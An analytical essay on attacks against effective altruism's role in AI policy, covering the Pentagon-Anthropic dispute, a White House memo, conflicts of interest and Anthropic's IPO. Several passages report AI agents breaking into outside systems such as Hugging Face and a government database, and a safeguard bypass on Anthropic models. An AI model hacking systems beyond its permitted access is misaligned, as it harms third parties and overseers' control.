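Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Many things other than donations could explain the gap, including differences in press freedom, economic growth and what people expect AI to do to their jobs. To attribute it to the donors, Sacks would need to show that Americans who had seen more donor-funded material trusted AI less than similar Americans who had seen little of it.

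Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about AI because of cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers billionaires talk about. If a campaign about extinction had created public distrust of AI, one would expect extinction to rank higher among people's worries. Adelstein's point fits the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which headlines about existential risk made people only somewhat more worried about it.

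Open Philanthropy objected to being portrayed as a purveyor of doom, saying that it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. Adelstein called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics claim. Hundreds of university laboratories, charities and blogs can take money from the same few people without following a common plan. They may still be slow to criticise those people, a worry Luke Kemp raised about funders who select for ideas like their own. Sacks went well beyond Kemp's concern when he claimed that the donors had bought a worldwide publicity campaign.

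### The Pentagon dispute

During a dispute over military AI in early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission" (quoted in Forlini). Anthropic had refused his department's demands about what Claude, the company's AI model, should be able to do.

He also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, a label the government more typically gives to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton (2026) in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. The government ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business.

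Anthropic sued, and by late March a federal court in California had issued a preliminary injunction against the department. Techdirt's *Hegseth's War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* (2026) welcomed the injunction as a victory for free speech. In August the same court ruled on the merits that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process, Techdirt reported. Calvert (2026), a writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, welcomed the ruling in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* and criticised officials who make flimsy allegations about security and insult businesses on social media. But Anthropic had also brought other challenges, and on 25 September Croxton reported that the company had lost its fight to remove the label.

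The theory of regulatory capture does not fit this episode well. A company that hopes for favourable rules has little to gain from defying the government that would write them, and Anthropic lost federal customers by doing so. Hegseth made a different complaint about control, that a private company was dictating terms to the armed forces. People who care about democratic control of the military can take that seriously. Still, refusing to supply something is a weak way to dictate terms, since the department could buy from someone else. The dispute also had nothing to do with extinction, so Hegseth's reference to effective altruism revealed more about whom he disliked than about what Anthropic had refused to do.

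### The campaign of September 2026

The wider campaign began after a series of warnings from inside the AI companies. Early in September, a software engineer named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and told interviewers that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with humanity's safety. Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned soon afterwards, and his former colleague Josh Engels said he had left for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *'Attempted Coup'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes all three departures.

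A senior Pentagon official was already answering such warnings by 11 September 2026, when Claims Journal published *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning*. Laboratory heads then joined in, with Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all calling for slower development after the hacking episodes.

Trump replied on Monday 14 September while talking to Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. "The robots will not be taking over," he said. "The whole thing is a hoax." On social media he likened fears of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would stay dominant in AI.

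Scribner reported that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that a deep-seated and "pretty dystopian" ideology lay behind the push for AI safety. Forlini adds that Michael called the ideology dangerous. Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, repeated his phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" and said that tougher regulation could handicap the country against its competitors. By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing an organised effort to portray effective altruists as the enemy.

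Critics also have an argument about China that does not depend on anyone's motives. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the United States may lose its lead, and someone else will build the dangerous AI anyway. Even a sincere campaigner could therefore do harm. This argument is better than the charge of fear-mongering, and it is strongest against rules that bind only American companies.

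The China argument has less force against an international slowdown, which would bind China as well, yet Trump rejected that idea too. He might think China would cheat, or that no slowdown is worth having because the danger is imaginary. Calling the danger a hoax commits him to the second view, which the China argument does not support.

Forlini suggests a more immediate reason for the campaign. Shares in AI companies had lifted the American stock market, and officials feared that any slowdown would bring it down. In her account, attacking effective altruism was a way to discredit a broader public anxiety before it led to legislation. This is a reporter's interpretation of motives and deserves the same caution as Sacks's. It would explain why officials targeted a small, little-known movement when the people calling for a slowdown included some of the country's most famous executives.

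### Sankar's "vanguard"

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the military, made the fullest case against the movement. The Free Press, an American news and opinion site, published his essay on the day of Trump's remarks to Huang. The editors presented the essay as a counterweight to the site's recent articles by the historian Niall Ferguson and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on the risk of catastrophe.

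In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) argues that effective altruism's ideas and money run through both the organizations that build AI and those that seek to govern it, which makes it the "unseen force driving AI safety discourse". He also objects to its ethics. Effective altruists rank all needs by a common calculus, so in his view they cannot explain why the United States should come before other countries, humans before other species, or anyone's own children before distant generations.

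Finally, Sankar compares effective altruists to Lenin, who wanted a small vanguard of revolutionaries to lead everyone else because he thought they alone understood where history was going. In Sankar's view, effective altruists believe they know what AI will do to humanity and conclude that they should chart its course while others comply. "The only thing they agree on about the future," he writes, is that the reader should not control it. He also presents Bankman-Fried as a warning that talk of saving humanity can hide self-interest.

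Parts of this criticism are right. Effective altruists do reject the idea that how much a person matters depends on their country, and Peter Singer's pond argument relies on rejecting it. Voters did not choose the movement's donors and cannot remove them. Gebru and other critics with very different politics had complained about the same concentration of power years earlier.

The comparison with Lenin is much weaker, because his party seized the state and banned its opponents, while campaigners for AI safety ask elected legislators to pass laws. They often lose, as they did when California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Sankar could reply that public consent means little if a few donors have paid for most of the experts. This is a serious objection to how expertise is funded, but it also applies to companies, including AI companies and defence contractors, that pay for their own lobbyists and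 research.

The evidence for Sankar's claim that "the EA crowd" is trying to restrict people's access to AI is also mixed. Anthropic did limit its Mythos models to organisations it had vetted, because the models were so good at finding security flaws, but it offered a related model, Fable 5, to everyone. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after someone found a way round their safeguards, which led Anthropic to shut off access to both. Techdirt pointed out that investors who had once warned that Joe Biden would shut down powerful models were now cheering Trump for doing it.

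Sankar opens the essay with Coxon's resignation, but Coxon's complaint was about Anthropic, the company that critics most often link to effective altruism. This counts against the charge, because a disciplined movement trying to win control of AI would not usually begin by denouncing a company on its own side.

### The memo

On 24 September, Axios reported on a memo that had begun to circulate in the White House that week. According to Curi and Caputo, who obtained a copy, its author is a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and possible machine minds over Americans.

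The memo names Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network, and the adviser calls their family and professional ties "The Anthropic knot". Anthropic has tried to distance itself from the movement, and both Amodeis reject the label. The memo also lists things likely to offend conservative readers, such as abortion, veganism, valuing animals so highly that human life loses its worth, and civil rights for "digital minds". Curi and Caputo note that the adviser does not directly tie any of these to Amodei. The adviser does not connect them to Bankman-Fried either, though the memo also names him.

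The memo places Amodei at the founding of effective altruism, although three people at Oxford started the movement as a pledge to give to charity. Its case also has a large gap, because it never shows that Amodei holds the opinions it associates with him. One effective altruist's concern for the welfare of shrimp is not evidence of Amodei's views on shrimp, much less of whether his company's models are safe.

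The list of priorities is partly fair, since the movement does send most of its health money abroad, and about a tenth of the money it moved in 2025 went to animal welfare. The phrase "future hypothetical people over the living" is harder to defend, because global health received half of the total. Singer replied similarly in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He objected to the line about shrimp and families, and pointed to $1.4 billion that GiveWell had directed to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives.

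Curi and Caputo also describe the politics behind the memo. Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety, and the midterm elections were approaching. Months earlier, some of Anthropic's staff had asked about a meeting with the president, but officials advised against it because, one of them said, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. Outside the president's circle, a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company called the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous, and dismissed what it says about AI safety.

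### Warnings from outside the movement

The warnings from Altman, Hassabis and Musk are hard to explain if effective altruism invented the alarm about AI. None of them speaks for the movement, and Altman has particularly little reason to help it, since an OpenAI board that included people with EA ties fired him in 2023. The three men compete with one another and with Amodei, and they disagree about a great deal. They called for a slower pace just after seeing AI agents break into other companies' systems. Those break-ins explain the timing of their warnings better than an Oxford philosophy dating from 2009.

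Sankar could answer that the movement had shaped these men's thinking long before. Effective altruists did put money into AI early, and Scribner mentions a reported $30 million from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI in 2017. That may help explain why the heads of AI companies talk so readily about catastrophe. It does not explain the hacking, and people can take an idea from a philosopher and later find evidence for it themselves.

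Andreessen has a better answer because his argument does not depend on effective altruism. Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Amodei all run large AI companies, and rivals who agree to slow down together look much more like a cartel than the supporters of SB 53 did. A binding limit on everyone could keep the same few companies in front, while a voluntary pause by the leaders would give everyone else time to catch up.

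But big companies also have interests on the other side. Curi and Caputo report that Huang and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, have been trying to spread a more positive message about AI. Nvidia sells more chips when its customers race one another. Because people can make money from both alarm and reassurance, knowing who profits does not show which is justified.

The people who resigned are harder to describe as bootleggers. Coxon says he left Anthropic before his shares had vested, so by his account he gave up money to speak. In Andreessen's terms he is a Baptist, and Andreessen would reply that sincere people make the best cover for cynical ones. That possibility is worth guarding against by checking whether the text of any slowdown the companies propose exempts small developers, still lets newcomers reach the frontier once they pass the same safety tests, and lets someone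 other than the leading companies decide when it ends.

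## The charge that it is tied to the companies it should restrain

David Sacks accuses effective altruism of trying to control AI companies, but other critics think it is much too friendly with them. These critics want binding limits on AI, and some want a complete stop. They object that the movement's donors bought shares in Anthropic, its members took jobs there, and its charities now hope to receive part of the proceeds.

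*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine about AI policy, on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Williams thinks effective altruists are now too entangled with the industry to hold it back and too willing to let AI systems inherit the future, and wants "humanists" to lead instead. Someone could accept the complaint about money without the one about beliefs, or the reverse.

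### Beliefs

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, had attacked the beliefs in the same magazine two months earlier. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

Utilitarians judge an action by the total wellbeing it produces. Suppose that AI systems can feel, and that running a thousand happy AI minds costs as much as keeping one person alive. Spending the money on the AI minds would then produce more total wellbeing, and someone who accepts this reasoning might consider human extinction justified.

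A utilitarian can also reject that conclusion. Nobody knows whether any AI feels anything, and a universe of machines that feel nothing would contain no wellbeing. It is also unclear how many people at AI companies hold the view Hendrycks describes, though an anonymous staff survey could give some idea. If many do, the usual safeguards will not help much, because conflict-of-interest rules cover money and family and would not apply to a safety researcher who owned no shares but was content to see humanity replaced.

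### Grants

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues that many EA institutions refuse to fund public campaigns for a pause because they fear losing influence with AI companies. If she is right, they are giving up one way of restraining the companies to keep that influence.

*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) supports Elmore's claim about the lack of money, but not her claim about the motive. Vael Gates, who founded the campaign group Humans in Control, calls grassroots groups "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates reports a shortage both at American charities that offer donors a tax deduction, which can do only limited lobbying, and at groups that may lobby freely, so tax law might explain part of the shortage but probably not all of it. Funders may instead think that protests put legislators off. Their written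 reasons for rejecting applications would show whether that or Elmore's explanation is closer to the truth.

Jacob Davis makes the broader complaint in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that AI safety grants mainly support a self-selecting community of researchers and activists, with its own conferences, think tanks and fellowships. He calculates that Coefficient Giving devoted nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million in 2025 grants to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and only about $150 million to global health and development. Effective altruists say they look for problems that are important, neglected and tractable. Davis thinks AI safety is not neglected, since investors have just valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and not tractable, since nobody has a reliable technical plan for safe AI.

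The figures depend on how one sorts the grants. Giving What We Can estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $350 million to global health in the same year, more than twice Davis's sum. His point about neglect also doesn't distinguish money for building AI from money for making it safe, though a field can have far too much of one and too little of the other.

Davis is more persuasive when he argues that safety research often helps AI companies. He cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers hoped it would make models behave well, and it also made them much better products. A grant for such work can therefore help a company that the donor wants to restrain, even if no money passes between them.

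Émile Torres worries about money flowing the other way, from the company to the movement. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, will bring the movement billions of dollars. Torres does not trust the movement with that much money and recalls, among other things, that the parent body of the Centre for Effective Altruism paid $18.5 million for a grand house in Oxfordshire, and that most members learned of the purchase only after Torres publicised it.

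Torres also points out that William MacAskill's early argument for earning to give included jobs at what MacAskill called "immoral organizations", provided donating the salary did enough good. An engineer who thinks Anthropic is dangerous could use the same reasoning to justify staying there to earn money to donate.

A friendlier critic, the writer Venkatesh Rao, has known many people in these circles for nearly twenty years. His *EA Safety* (2026) treats effective altruism, its charities, AI safety research and parts of the AI industry as a single "formation" whose growing power needs checks and balances. He thinks arguing about who counts as a member is pointless. That is sensible here, because a tie can distort someone's judgement whether or not they accept the label.

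### The ties by date

The people involved published some of the best evidence themselves. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes the grant that put Holden Karnofsky, then the funder's executive director, on OpenAI's board. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) links to a blog post by Dario Amodei about his own giving and to the website for Karnofsky's wedding to Amodei's sister Daniela, who is now Anthropic's president. The wedding site described the couple as "both excited about effective altruism". Both Amodeis now reject the effective altruism label.

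The evidence on shareholdings is weaker because it comes mostly from the press. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article on Dustin Moskovitz's stake. A June 2026 news story, *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, names Skype's Jaan Tallinn among the company's first backers. The figures for FTX come from *Anthropic's S-1*, published by the investment site Augment.

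| Date | Tie | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Dario Amodei writes a guest post for GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded, on where to give $10,000 | Blog post, linked by Shultz |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy awards OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky is to join its board | Open Philanthropy |
| 2017 | Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei put up their wedding website | Website, linked by Shultz |
| From 2021 | Moskovitz and Tallinn invest early in Anthropic, and Moskovitz becomes a non-voting board observer | Press reports, including the one in Jacobine |
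| 2021 | FTX invests in Anthropic | Augment |
| 2024 | FTX's bankruptcy estate sells its stake of roughly 8% for a reported $884 million | Augment |
| Early 2025 | Moskovitz and Cari Tuna move their stake into a nonprofit they do not name | Spokesman, in Jacobine |
| 2025 | Karnofsky takes a job at Anthropic | Press reports |

The FTX estate's sale implied a value of about $11 billion for the whole company, less than a hundredth of the valuation at which investors bought in November 2026. Anyone who kept an early stake is therefore much richer, at least on paper.

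### What a conflict of interest is

People have a conflict of interest when they owe someone an honest judgement and have a personal stake in the result. A judge whose brother is on trial has a conflict even if she would sentence him fairly, because nobody else can be sure that she would.

American law is strictest with government officials. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for federal executive staff to work on a matter that affects their own finances or those of a spouse, minor child, business partner or outside employer. A separate ethics regulation covers looser ties. Unless their agency clears them, officials should step aside when a matter would affect a household member's finances and a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality.

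Private donors have much more freedom. Tax law bars a private foundation from most deals with its main donors, its managers and their families, such as buying property from them. But it lets a donor own part of an AI company while paying for research into whether AI is safe. Grantmakers mostly have to write their own rules for such cases, and have three main remedies.

Disclosing the tie lets people treat the judgement with more caution, but the interest is still there and nobody knows how much caution is enough.

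Recusal means that the person with the tie takes no part in the decision. It works well if colleagues without the tie know enough to decide, but such colleagues are hard to find in a field where the experts share employers and friends and sometimes live together.

Divestment means giving up a financial interest, usually by selling shares. It can entirely remove a financial conflict of interest, but not a conflict that arises from a marriage.

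### The OpenAI grant as a worked example

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million in total, at $10 million a year for three years. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week, press for research on keeping AI under control, and oversee safety and governance with one other board member.

The funder made the award in March 2017 and published its reasons that month. Under "Relationship disclosures", near the end of the page, it stated that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

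The disclosure was prompt and specific, and anyone could read it on the funder's website while the grant still had three years to run. Critics who present these ties as a recent discovery are mistaken.

The page does not record whether anyone was recused from the grant decision. According to the page, the funder regarded OpenAI and DeepMind as the best organisations to work with, based "in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and the page lists talks with those advisers among the steps that led to the grant. Two of the advisers worked at OpenAI, but the page does not record whether they advised on this grant, or whether Karnofsky helped to decide on a grant that would give him a board seat and fund his housemates' employer. If he had been a federal official, the regulation on household members would probably have required him to step aside or ask for clearance.

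Divestment was hardly relevant because Open Philanthropy took no shares in OpenAI. Without shares, it could not make a profit, but the friendships and the engagement remained.

Within weeks, the blogger Ben Hoffman raised a different objection in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). By his count, the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI was mainly getting an endorsement, since a respected safety funder was now vouching for it. Open Philanthropy, which had expected the size to surprise people, replied that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that only studied the risks. That forecast has held up well, but it does not address Hoffman's objection, because an endorsement is worth more to a company that becomes powerful.

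The 2017 disclosure about housemates at OpenAI also went out of date, and a grantmaker that relies on disclosure has to keep it current. By 2021 the Amodeis had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, with Moskovitz among the investors. Karnofsky was still at Open Philanthropy, so his wife now helped to run a company partly owned by his employer's main donor.

### What the share sale changes

*Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest IPO on record. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and fell 13% on the second.

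Much of the money that could reach charity would come from two promises. Anthropic has committed about 847 million shares, or 5% of its stock, to a new Public Benefit Fund. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The table shows roughly what both promises would be worth at different share prices.

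| Share price | Public Benefit Fund | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (IPO price) | $70 billion | $112 billion |
| $97.17 (first close) | $82 billion | $131 billion |
| $84.50 (after the 13% fall) | $72 billion | $114 billion |
| $41.50 (half the IPO price) | $35 billion | $56 billion |

Over two days of trading, the value of the founders' pledge rose by $19 billion and then lost most of that gain. By Pollard's figure, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion in grants since 2014, so one day's movement in Anthropic's share price can change the value of the pledge by more than that total.

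Anthropic's employees have also pledged to give. Faisal reports TechCrunch's estimate of $156 billion for charity, which combines the fund, then worth about $80 billion, with $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion that Anthropic would add to match them. The $23 billion is too small to include the founders' full pledge, so the estimates cover different things, and adding them together could count some shares twice.

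These totals do not show how much EA-linked groups will receive, and nobody has published a breakdown. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, many of whom cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring. Shultz mentions reports that some plan to give to EA-linked organisations. At least one co-founder intends to support Trump Accounts, the administration's savings scheme for children. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told a public discussion in July that he did not expect his organisation to be "overwhelmingly dominant". Still, a tenth of the founders' pledge would be worth more than everything Coefficient Giving has given away so far. Torres's prediction of billions therefore looks very likely to prove correct unless the share price collapses or the founders change their minds.

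Even if the founders fulfill their promise completely, they will still have a large personal interest in Anthropic's success. The fifth they plan to keep is worth about $28 billion at the IPO price, or $4 billion each if they hold equal amounts.

### Whether giving the shares away removes the conflict

Moskovitz and Tuna have gone further than the founders. Their spokesman told the New York Times that they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so they would not personally profit from selling it. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," Moskovitz said in the article that Jacobine quotes.

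If the spokesman's account is right, the transfer answers the accusation that they fund AI safety to enrich themselves. Some financial interest remains, because a charity that owns Anthropic shares can spend more when their price rises.

The financial tie matters especially for people who measure good in numbers. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would take about $11 billion from the founders' pledge. GiveWell's malaria results for 2021 imply a cost of roughly $5,200 per life saved, so that money could save about two million lives. The true number would be lower, because costs would rise as charities ran out of cheap ways to save people and much of the money will go elsewhere. Still, the estimate could make a completely selfless donor hesitate to back a law that would halve the company's value.

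Outsiders also cannot check how large this interest is, since the spokesman would not name the nonprofit. In a post on X, Kevin Bass (2026), a hostile critic of the company, alleges that the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, holds the stake and that the stake grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He concludes that METR, which tests AI systems, cannot judge Anthropic independently because its funding comes from the same source.

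No one has confirmed the allegation. Bass's phrase "on Anthropic's payroll" is wrong even if he is right about the shares, because a grant from a foundation that owns stock is not a salary from the company. He also gives no example of METR softening a finding. But he raises a question that the couple could easily answer by naming the nonprofit and publishing a timetable for selling the shares. If the recipient is their own foundation, it should disclose the stake whenever it makes a grant to a group that evaluates Anthropic.

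Giving away the profit from shares does not always mean giving up control of them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two charitable shareholders have given Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, irrevocable proxies, which let him vote their shares.

The founders' power does not depend on their wealth either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with regulators before the sale, describes a single special share that has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A company belonging to the seven founders holds that share, so they would keep those votes even if they gave away all their other shares.

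Anthropic has one safeguard meant to provide disinterested judgement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The first trustees included Jason Matheny of RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy has funded. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, examined the company's filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He concludes that the founders and employees, who hold a great deal of stock, can together overrule the trust, and that it looks like a sound body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

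### What a place inside has bought

Defenders of these ties reply that AI companies will build powerful systems whether or not charities approve, so a safety-minded director, investor or employee may do more good inside a company than a critic can outside it. Open Philanthropy made this argument for its partnership with OpenAI in 2017 and, to its credit, said how it would judge the result. It planned a review every year and a deeper one after three years to assess whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities".

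The fullest public answer comes from an informal online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*. One commenter, who had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, reported that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The commenter added that it is hard to show what any one director changed, which is probably true of most boards. The commenter therefore named no decision that OpenAI would have made differently without Karnofsky.

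Commenters then discussed whether the grant did harm by helping OpenAI grow. The same commenter thought OpenAI would certainly have started anyway and would only have looked for new investors sooner. Another compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, with each draw costing $1 million and having perhaps a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. With those invented numbers, $30 million buys 30 draws and a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. For a laboratory that could already afford 300 draws, 30 more raise the chance only from about 95% to 96%. So the harm depends on how much other money OpenAI could have raised, and its founders had promised up to $1 billion.

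If OpenAI could easily have replaced the $30 million, as that defence claims, the grant gave Karnofsky little leverage, and any influence he had must have come from persuasion. Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more of a business, so persuasion did not keep it on the course its early donors wanted. Karnofsky had already left the board when it fired Sam Altman in 2023.

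Anthropic is harder to judge because people who worry about AI founded it. It has held back at real cost, for example by refusing the Pentagon's demands and limiting access to its Mythos models. So a company with many EA-linked staff and early investors can show restraint even when it is expensive. But this does not show that the investors influenced those decisions, since the founders may have held the same views without them.

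Anthropic's political record is mixed. It backed California's SB 53 when other large AI companies would not. But *What is up with Anthropic’s public communications?*, an earlier complaint from within the AI safety community, criticized the company for warning of overregulation and joining TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 1047. The complaint argued that a responsible laboratory would have used its position to make strong rules easier to pass.

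Employees face the same problem on a smaller scale. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic because he thought working there might be the best way to help. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to quit or to see his shares lose value, and admitted that some risk of "distorting incentives" would remain. A reader asked why he was taking shares at all, when his job might require him to conclude that a model was unsafe to release. It is a fair question, and a company could spare its safety staff this conflict by paying them entirely in cash.

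Moskovitz himself now sounds unsure that his investment worked. As a board observer, he could attend meetings but not vote. On the day the shares began trading, he told the New York Times that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing". It was odd for an early investor to have to ask this of Anthropic through a newspaper, though he may have wanted its rivals to hear it too.

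## How those accused defend themselves

People accused of effective altruism tend to either accept the label and try to explain it or say that it does not apply to them. The second response is most visible at Anthropic.

By November 2026, the New York Post had called effective altruism a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller, a conservative news site, had called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". In a report by the news agency AFP, republished by eNCA, Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism treated the attention as a chance to explain the movement, since "people are curious to learn about us now." He thinks the movement's ideas are just strange enough that people misread them in good faith, and that its members could explain better how they handle hard trade-offs.

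### A question with no leader

Defenders describe effective altruism as the question of how someone can do the most good with their time and money. People who ask it can reach different answers. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian nonprofit and attended the movement's New York conference in October, called it "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, is glad that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, though he admits that "sometimes the story doesn't get told." Robinson says that AI safety gets the most emphasis at the moment, but that it would be false to say that effective altruism is AI safety.

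This is a good answer to guilt by association. If nobody sets a party line, an essay on the inner life of shrimp represents only its author's view, and the White House memo was wrong to present "shrimp over families" as the whole movement's view. The disagreements are also real, since many of Anthropic's employees have EA ties and so do some of its fiercest opponents.

Saying that effective altruism has no leader is a poor answer to complaints about power. Coefficient Giving moved about half of the movement's $2 billion in 2025, and a donor that size can decide which answers get funded without a formal title. The lack of a leader makes the problem worse, because outsiders have nobody to hold responsible.

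The question of how to do good effectively is also less neutral than it sounds, because it usually comes with beliefs that already answer part of it. Almost everyone would like to do good effectively, including critics such as Palantir's Shyam Sankar, but people disagree about those beliefs. Coefficient Giving still holds that a person's worth does not depend on their birthplace and that the suffering of animals counts too. Sankar objects to where the first of these beliefs leads.

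### Singer's reply to the Defense Department

Peter Singer responded to the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on 20 October 2026. He wrote that the post revealed much more about the department than about the movement he had helped to launch. He contrasted the tens of thousands of people who give to effective charities and choose careers that help others with an administration whose foreign aid cuts, according to research he cites, have probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths.

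Singer also argued that the movement had been right about AI. About ten years ago, its members warned that AI systems might not do what people wanted. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into the Australian government's Medicare database. Anthropic's agents also hacked outside systems. Singer does not consider himself a doomer and thinks AI can go well.

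The warning was early and events have confirmed it, but it was modest. Singer describes a "misaligned" AI as one with a propensity to want to destroy humanity. Researchers normally use the word for any system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and the break-ins are evidence only of that. Judging the movement's forecasting record would also require counting its failed predictions, which Singer does not do. Timnit Gebru could even use his examples against him, because Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to the company whose agents broke into Hugging Face.

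The comparison with aid cuts does not really answer the slogan, because a government may owe its own citizens more than it owes foreigners, even if a private donor does not. Singer could accept that and still find the slogan silly, since someone who buys bed nets for Nigeria takes no money from American defense. But if effective altruists persuade Congress to slow down American AI companies, the result affects every American, including those who think their country should come first.

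### Worry outside the movement

Singer adds that the administration is out of step with the public, since more than two thirds of Americans are concerned about the pace of AI development. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of respondents thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Curi and Caputo describe AI safety as a concern of both parties. The worry is common enough that it is difficult to dismiss as a belief confined to one sect.

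Public worry about AI could still have started with effective altruists, since the polls came after a decade of EA-funded research and advocacy. Some defenders are proud of the connection. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the New York conference, said he had found the movement's interest in AI "a little bit off-putting" before deciding he was wrong. He told AFP that without those pioneers, nobody would take the issue very seriously even today. Singer also credits effective altruists with inspiring the heads of AI companies to call for a slower pace.

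Defenders cannot take credit for spreading the concern and also say that the movement had little to do with it. They could consistently say that effective altruists warned about the risks early, other people listened, and the hacking episodes then gave everyone their own reasons to worry. That would concede much of the influence David Sacks complains about, but not that anyone was fooled.

### When the source of a warning matters

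When critics trace a warning about AI to an EA-linked grant, defenders reply that rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. They are right that the grant cannot make the warning false. But it can give listeners less reason to believe the warning if they have to take the speaker's word for it.

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and then someone warns that it is. How much she should change her mind depends on how likely that person was to give the warning even if the model were safe. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, divides the chance of a true warning by the chance of any warning. For the independent tester in the table, that is 0.1 × 0.9 divided by (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 50%. All the inputs are invented.

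| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the model is dangerous | Chance of a warning if it is safe | Senator's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tester | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Tester whose donor likes alarming results | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Someone who warns about every model | 100% | 100% | 10% |

In this example, the donor's preferences halve the value of the tester's warning, but the senator should still be more worried than she was before. Even a warning from someone who warns about everything would leave her estimate unchanged at 10%. Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax requires an estimate near zero, and knowing who funds the warnings cannot by itself lower her estimate that far.

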